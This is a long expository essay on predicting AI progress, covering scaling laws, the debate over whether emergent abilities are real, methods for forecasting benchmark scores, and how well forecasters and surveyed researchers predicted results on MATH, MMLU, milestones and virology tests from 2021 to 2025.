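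The exponents are small, so the loss falls steadily, but each reduction takes a large increase in scale. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power, since 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word, but it had already held over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale for some of these quantities. GPT-3 extended the computing trend by two more orders of magnitude with hardly any deviation.

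### Why the loss does not reveal the abilities

By the first formula, loss falls from 1.95 to 1.60 between the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and the full model, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token rises from 14% to 20%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 8% to 80% over the same step. All versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%.

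A language model's average loss can be predictable even when its ability to add is not, because sums are a tiny part of the text. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3, on those tokens, and a model that can add has a loss close to zero. Learning to add then lowers the average loss by about 0.0000023, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is much easier to predict than a particular day.

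Two models with the same loss can also have different skills, since one may be better at sums and the other at recipes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 demonstration that models with almost identical losses can differ substantially in how well they perform tasks. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this from the start, using the analogy of an economy, whose steady growth does not show which technologies are producing it.

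Ganguli and colleagues give two more examples of uneven progress. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. The version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of correct programs hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled.

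"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) also describes a source of surprise unrelated to model size. A language model accepts any text as input, so it may have abilities that no one has tried to use. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 to tell fantasy stories, but players found that with the right input they could get it to discuss any subject.

Because a large model's loss is predictable, building one is a fairly safe investment. Companies therefore build these models and may then release them without knowing most of what they can do.

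### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, this means performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. The paper collects dozens of cases.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
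|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |

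GPT-3's own developers drew the wrong conclusion from the last case, the Word in Context task. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it however they phrased the question, and Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was the model's design, which processes text in only one direction. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, later did better than chance on the task once it was large enough.

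These thresholds can differ from one model to another. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA only at 68 billion. Training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with tens of billions of parameters, but other researchers soon made it work on smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues point out that better data can also lower a threshold.

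The jumps also look steeper than the evidence warrants. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a more than thirteenfold difference. Accuracy at addition rose a great deal between those two sizes, but nobody knows how abruptly.

### A ten-step answer

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, the model scores *p*¹⁰.

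| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then shoots up. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. A model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions, so it will usually appear completely unable to do the task.

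Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by giving versions of GPT-3 two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept the right-or-wrong marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claimed cases. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

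Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. They agreed that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and they had seen the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improve in small models whose scores stayed flat. But scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where models don't have to get a long answer completely right.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple choice also has a threshold, because a question counts as correct only when the model gives the right option the highest probability. If that option rises from 0.20 to 0.40 while its strongest rival falls from 0.45 to 0.35, the score goes from 0 to 1. They rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. But the threshold explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. If different questions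 crossed it at different model sizes, the total would rise gradually, so a sharp rise requires many questions to cross at about the same size.

The choice of scoring rule can also create an apparent jump. Simple networks that compress and reconstruct images get steadily better as they grow, but they seem to acquire the ability suddenly if one counts only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error. BIG-Bench also has so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family (roughly 220 × 40 × 10, or 88,000) that some are bound to show a jump by chance.

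### Why the jump still matters

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more careful, stating in its limitations section that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

The result removes one reason for believing that something changes abruptly inside a model when it reaches a certain size. It also shows why forecasters should measure partial success. A researcher who sees accuracy per step rise from 0.50 to 0.80 has good reason to expect that a larger model will soon complete the task, but one who sees only a score of 0.1% does not.

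But the strict score is often the one that matters. A ten-step calculation with one mistake usually gives the wrong answer, and a program with one serious bug may not run. If accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, a tool that failed nine times in ten on ten-step tasks will succeed more often than not.

The same is true for an overseer who wants to know whether a model can carry out a ten-step cyberattack. Within one or two generations, the model may go from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time, even if its accuracy per step rises smoothly. If an attacker can try repeatedly, the model becomes dangerous even earlier, because an 11% chance of success per attempt gives a 68% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

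Schaeffer and colleagues also found their smooth measures only after the larger models existed. To predict a jump, a forecaster has to know in advance that the task matters, how many steps it takes and how accurate a future model will be at each one. Partial progress is easy to score on exam sums, because every digit has a right answer, but much harder to score on a scientific discovery.

### Are any of the jumps real?

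Some sudden changes remain when the metric changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. No scoring rule can remove that threshold, but this doesn't show that GPT-3 learned to add by crossing a similar one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in small models that appear in several continuous measures at once, which a single badly chosen metric could not produce.

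Du and colleagues related abilities to a model's loss instead of its size. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that some abilities appear when loss falls below a certain threshold, and that the threshold remained under continuous metrics. If this holds widely, it could give some warning of new abilities. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that developers could learn which loss goes with which kind of ability and prepare before a training run reaches it, though so far this is only a research proposal.

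Researchers also disagree about what counts as an ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a study by Lu and others that attributes the supposed emergent abilities to learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. That may explain well how a model does a task, but it does not make it easier to predict which tasks the model will do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and subset of questions, and if someone can identify a new mechanism inside the model. Few of the examples from 2022 have met all these conditions, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

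### Predicting task scores

By 2026 researchers had several ways to predict a model's score on a task before training the model or testing it fully. The most direct is to fit a curve to the scores of smaller models and extend it to a larger training budget. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that this works on several popular benchmarks, and also applies the method to a model's chance of solving a programming problem within a given number of attempts.

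A second method first predicts the loss on the task's correct answers, which tends to change smoothly, and then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into an accuracy. The method is weakest where the curve is steep, because small errors in the predicted loss become large errors in accuracy. In the ten-step example, if a forecaster can only narrow the accuracy per step to between 0.92 and 0.98, the final score could be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

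Other methods use more information than model size alone. In 2024 Ruan and others used the benchmark scores of public models to estimate an underlying scale of ability, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. That paper's own method aims only to rank models, by checking how well each one predicts the steps of expert solutions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the length of the prompt to the formula and accurately predicts the scores of two sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

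The method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) is among the most accurate forecasting methods. It trains a second neural network to predict how a model's accuracy will develop, based on the model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

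An average error of two points is impressive, but it can hide a large miss. A method that was wrong by one point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the last would have almost the same average, and people would call the last result a surprise. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also notes that some tasks stop improving as models grow and others get worse, so no single type of curve fits them all. According to a 2025 study cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, only a minority of scaling laws for tasks extrapolate reliably.

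The fits can also fail because developers change more than scale. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reported that accuracy on its competition problems rose so slowly with model size that better algorithms would probably be needed, yet a model reached 50% by June 2022. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two changes developers have made since then. They have added long training by trial and error, and they have let models spend more computing power on each answer. A curve fitted only to the size of the original training run leaves out both changes.

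All of these methods work only if somebody has already written down the task and tried that way of using the model. In 2020 nobody could have fitted a curve to how well GPT-3 performed when prompted to reason step by step, because researchers discovered how much that helped only about two years after the model came out.

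## 2021 to 2025: the first scored forecasts of AI progress

Most of the predictions about chess, Go and language models were remarks in speeches, interviews and papers. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers could score forecasts that gave probabilities for fixed lists of questions. Forecasters had usually underestimated how well language models would do on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but had overestimated several other things on the same lists.

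### Four benchmarks and a deadline

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had helped to build, and MMLU, the exam questions on which GPT-3 and Gopher had improved unevenly. The other two tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos and whether it could classify images altered to fool it. Forecasters on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities, competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

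| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Models came within two points of the 2025 forecast in 2022.

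Even the forecast for 2025 had surprised Steinhardt, who had expected MATH to stay hard for some time. When the group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt suspected that a typical AI researcher would have made a worse forecast than Hypermind's, but researchers had not written down forecasts that he could check this against.

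The conditions of the contest may explain some of the forecasters' errors. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who could enter any distribution they liked. The MATH score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, another experienced forecaster who had published predictions on the same questions, thought the limit on ranges might explain the error on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH.

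The timing was also unlucky, because Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had chosen 29 June as the deadline, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high instead of almost 38 points too low.

A good forecast would have given more weight to a jump at some point in the year, even though nobody could have predicted the day. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which GPT-3 later did well, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by mid-2021, so the forecasters had little reason to be confident that its scores would rise slowly.

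### A better second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU was at the 66th percentile. The combined forecast on Metaculus was similar, and Steinhardt judged it slightly better than his.

The Hypermind forecasters had a month longer, until mid-August, but they missed on MMLU for the second year running, with GPT-4's score far above their range. In July their median had been 72.5%. Steinhardt had publicly called that too low because he estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. The forecasters did better on MATH, where their fairly narrow range contained the result.

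Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than his numbers. He correctly expected most of MMLU's improvement to come from scaling models up, but when forecasting MATH he forgot that newer models would also train on more data. With only two results, it is hard to say how much of his success was skill.

The MATH result also depended on the rules, which barred calculators and some kinds of training data. The paper that set the record described another method that added about ten points, but that method's training data broke the rules. In August 2023 another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Models could therefore do better than the official 69.6%, and a forecast that was slightly too high for the official score might have been too low under looser rules.

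### Sixty-nine questions on Metaculus

Steinhardt's contests covered only benchmarks, but in 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus questions on a wider range of topics, with answers due between six months and more than six years later. Across the 69 questions that could be scored, forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and research papers, and these errors cancelled out. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain that.

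Forecasts that were too high for computing power or the number of papers are weak evidence that forecasters expected too much of AI itself. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in a given six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions measured AI more directly.

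The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 70% of them beat a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type (higher scores are better). Forecasts were no better on questions that were due to resolve sooner or that attracted more forecasters.

When these forecasts were too high, they were often much too high. Results fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th. Forecasters had therefore been too confident about the quantities they overestimated, as Hypermind's forecasters had been about MATH.

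Earlier analyses had not found that people underestimated AI. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy also checked 34 questions from a smaller Metaculus tournament, held in late 2019 and early 2020 with leading forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no bias. These analyses covered different questions as well as different years, so we can't tell from them whether forecasters had changed or the field had started to move faster than they expected.

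### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that produced the Olympiad forecasts ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other and revise their answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, and according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

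By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests. For those four, the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
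| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' errors were mild except on the Olympiad. Events with a 25% chance happen often, and the QuALITY result was close to the middle of what the experts expected. The superforecasters gave three of the four outcomes less than a 10% chance.

On each of the four tests, the experts gave the outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models raised the scores on all four, so the results were not independent. The evidence for the experts is therefore probably not much stronger than a single ratio, and well short of the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying all four together.

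Some superforecasters may not have known what AI could already do. In the first stage, which most completed around July 2022, they put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% by 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage. By then at least one participant had cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating AI again.

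The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and people forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. Experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

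In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may have understood AI better than the superforecasters, but the same pattern would appear if specialists tended to be optimistic about technology in their own field.

Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

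The comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules do well. It doesn't show that extending a trend line would have predicted the AI results. Minerva's score on MATH was far above the earlier trend, and a forecaster who assumed no change would have done worse on that question than almost anyone in the tournament.

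The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to decide whose views on long-term risk to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of various catastrophic risks. The superforecasters' poor record on AI tests is therefore little help in judging their estimates of those risks. The next large batch of questions is due to be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

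### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. They only had to fill in a questionnaire, whereas the tournament's experts had volunteered for months of forecasting. It questioned 352 researchers in 2016, about 740 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, with nearly the same questions each time.

The most famous question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the combined answers from all three surveys.

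| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI even odds of being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years, to an earlier date, in the fourteen months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nobody can score these dates yet, but such a large shift means that events in those months were well ahead of what researchers had expected. A forecaster who has already taken the available evidence into account should be as likely to move a date later as earlier.

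The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, and some of these are easier to score. Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts after six and a half years. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then and that ten had been reached, though he thought the number reached could be anywhere from seven to fifteen because many of the judgements were subjective.

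Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29). AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and controlling robots.

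Alexander reached a similar conclusion about the 2016 forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counting six milestones that came earlier than the researchers' median date and six that came later. Only one error fell outside their 90% range. The researchers had been confident that AI would already have beaten the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*, but it had not.

The 2022 survey did much worse on the same 32 milestones. By Alexander's count, nine came earlier than predicted and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players, including a World Series champion, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five three months after the survey closed, though respondents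 had expected them to take four to ten years.

The score of nine milestones early and none late overstates the survey's error, because none could yet have been late. The earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023. Levermore's method is fairer because it compares the number of milestones expected by a given date with the number that happened. Even if the respondents had given every milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2023, they should have expected only about three of the 32. Nine happened, so the survey did underestimate AI, although a single model achieved more than half of them.

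Alexander also noticed that over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. In 2016 the researchers had expected a good history essay in 2023, which by Alexander's reckoning was exactly right, but in 2022 they said 2025. That suggests some of the success in 2016 was luck, because people who always say that a moderately hard task is about seven years away will be right only if they happen to be asked about seven years before AI can do it.

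By the following survey, the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 milestones had moved earlier and 11 had moved later, with an average change of one year. The 2023 respondents thought mathematics would be among the last things AI would master. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top journals, and 27 to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

In general, they did expect AI to surprise people. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% that such systems would often behave in ways that surprised humans.

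### How the wording changed the dates

In 2023, the even-odds dates for the two main questions in these surveys were 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines doing every occupation. Each of the earlier surveys also had a gap of more than sixty years. The dates should be similar, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job that consists of those tasks. Respondents may have read the questions differently, for instance by thinking of physical work only when a question mentioned jobs. Either way, most of them can't have had a settled view about the date.

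A subtler change of wording also affected the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents by what year a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. It gave the other half a set of years and asked how likely the milestone was by each one. On the question about every task, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because they had no evidence about which was more accurate.

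Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, showed that the published dates also depend heavily on how the analyst combines the answers. Pooling the questions about tasks and occupations, and taking the median respondent instead of averaging the probabilities, moves the date for a 50% chance of full automation from 2047 to 2073. By this combined estimate, researchers gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski was unsure whether the median was the better choice, but argued that the survey's readers should stop relying on a single year. He also found that people quoted the answer about tasks much more often than the answer about occupations, which gave a later date.

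The same problem affects the narrower milestones. According to Levermore, the 2016 respondents who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song said in ten years. Those who were asked how likely this was within ten years said 27.5%. A song that arrived at the ten-year mark would be on time by the first answer and early by the second.

An error of a few years in these surveys is therefore weak evidence. The shift between 2022 and 2023 is stronger evidence because the wording stayed the same. Even the version of the question that drew longer forecasts yielded 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

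### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems with experiments on viruses.

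Most participants thought it would take until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's model o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most participants had also placed a second ability, answering long questions about biological threats, in the 2030s, and it had probably arrived as well.

This affects the participants' other answers. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. A model already did, so an official who read only the first number would have seen one-fifth of the risk that the experts estimated under those conditions.

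Forecasters had underestimated how well models would do on a written test, but the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that they overestimated how much models would help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, had measured that help in a randomised trial in mid-2025. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak once they knew the trial's result. Superforecasters also did better here than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

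### The forecasts side by side

| Forecasts | Who made them | What could be scored | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's first contest, 2021 | 60 to 70 Hypermind forecasters | 4 benchmarks, June 2022 | Far too low on MATH and MMLU, slightly low on video, somewhat high on altered images |
| Forecasts for June 2023, made in 2022 | Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind | 2 benchmarks | Steinhardt and Metaculus close on both, Hypermind far too low on MMLU |
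| Open Philanthropy's questions, from 2019 | Metaculus members | 69 of 111 questions by June 2023 | Too low on benchmarks, too high on computing power and papers |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 169 superforecasters and experts | 38 of 172 questions by mid-2025 | Too low on AI, especially among superforecasters, and too high on climate technology |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 32 milestones, by early 2023 | Balanced |
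| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | About 740 AI researchers | The same 32 milestones, in 2023 | Too late on nine, with the rest not yet due |
| Biological-risk study, published 2025 | 46 experts and 22 generalists | 1 virology test, April 2025 | At least five years too late |

Several rows of the table partly cover the same events, so they are not fully independent evidence that forecasters underestimated AI. MATH and MMLU appear in both of Steinhardt's rounds and in the tournament, and the systems that raised those scores also reached milestones in the AI Impacts survey.

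Three advances account for most of the large underestimates. Minerva produced the MATH result of June 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which arrived within the next nine months, explain most of the early milestones and Hypermind's second miss. The virology and Olympiad results of 2025 both came from models trained to reason at length before answering. If these count as three independent surprises, unbiased forecasters would err in the same direction on all three one time in four (2 × (½)³). By that measure, the evidence for a consistent bias is weak.

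The size of the misses is stronger evidence. In each case at least one group had given the result less than a 10% chance, and a well-calibrated forecaster would see three such results in a row only one time in a thousand. That figure is too extreme, because no single group made all three forecasts and other groups did better on some of them. Still, the misses suggest that many forecasters were overconfident, as do the Metaculus forecasts that were much too high. The evidence better supports overconfidence about AI in both directions than a general tendency to underestimate it.

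Forecasters tended to underestimate how well language models would do on written tests. In the same contests and surveys, progress on altered images, robots and video games was mostly slower than they expected. MATH and MMLU were also hard for the models of the time, so the forecasting errors on them may not apply to AI in general.

Bad luck is least plausible as an explanation when the forecast was about something that had already happened. Forecasters can be unlucky about what researchers will discover next year, but the respondents who expected AI to win at poker in 2027 chose a date eight years after it had done so. Some of them may have assumed that a survey about the future would not list things AI had already done. That assumption would not explain the errors about the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, or about the virologists' test, which was only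 months away when the experts answered.

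## 2025 and 2026: what forecasters expected and what happened

By the end of 2024, forecasters could see from MATH, MMLU and ChatGPT that people had underestimated AI, and could adjust their forecasts. Some did, and their forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were fairly accurate. But many forecasts for 2026 were too low again, and AI researchers' date for solving the most famous problems in mathematics was wrong by almost three decades. In the same two years, several prominent predictions overestimated AI's effect on people's work.

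### The AI Digest survey

Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, who had answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave even odds for 2047. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

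Their median is therefore useful mainly for testing whether people who expect very fast progress expect too much. It shows little about what AI researchers or the public believed.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
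| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

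A little over a third of respondents also gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges did, very close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasts. The share of ranges that contained the OSWorld result may be slightly out of date, because Epoch AI raised that result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The correction also means that the median forecast of 60% was less accurate than it first appeared.

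The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The 24% was OpenAI's measurement, whereas Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final score, measured at most about 18.7% for o3. By Epoch AI's measurements, the score rose by 22 points in 2025, while the median forecast was 16 points above the survey's starting value.

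The median forecast was furthest from the actual result on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons given by a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some had judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend in scores. Others expected companies not to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, some respondents assumed that scores would keep rising to nearly 90%. The models that Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model came close to that.

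The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion a year used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4 (16/4.7), which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

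Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI thinks respondents gave the weapons rating a low chance mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without expert knowledge of biology. But a company's rating is weaker evidence of that help than a trial, and in Active Site's laboratory trial, models helped novices less than forecasters had expected.

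People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but chance could explain the difference. The benchmark results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of the next decade.

### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey in 2025 and chose its members more carefully. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which includes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

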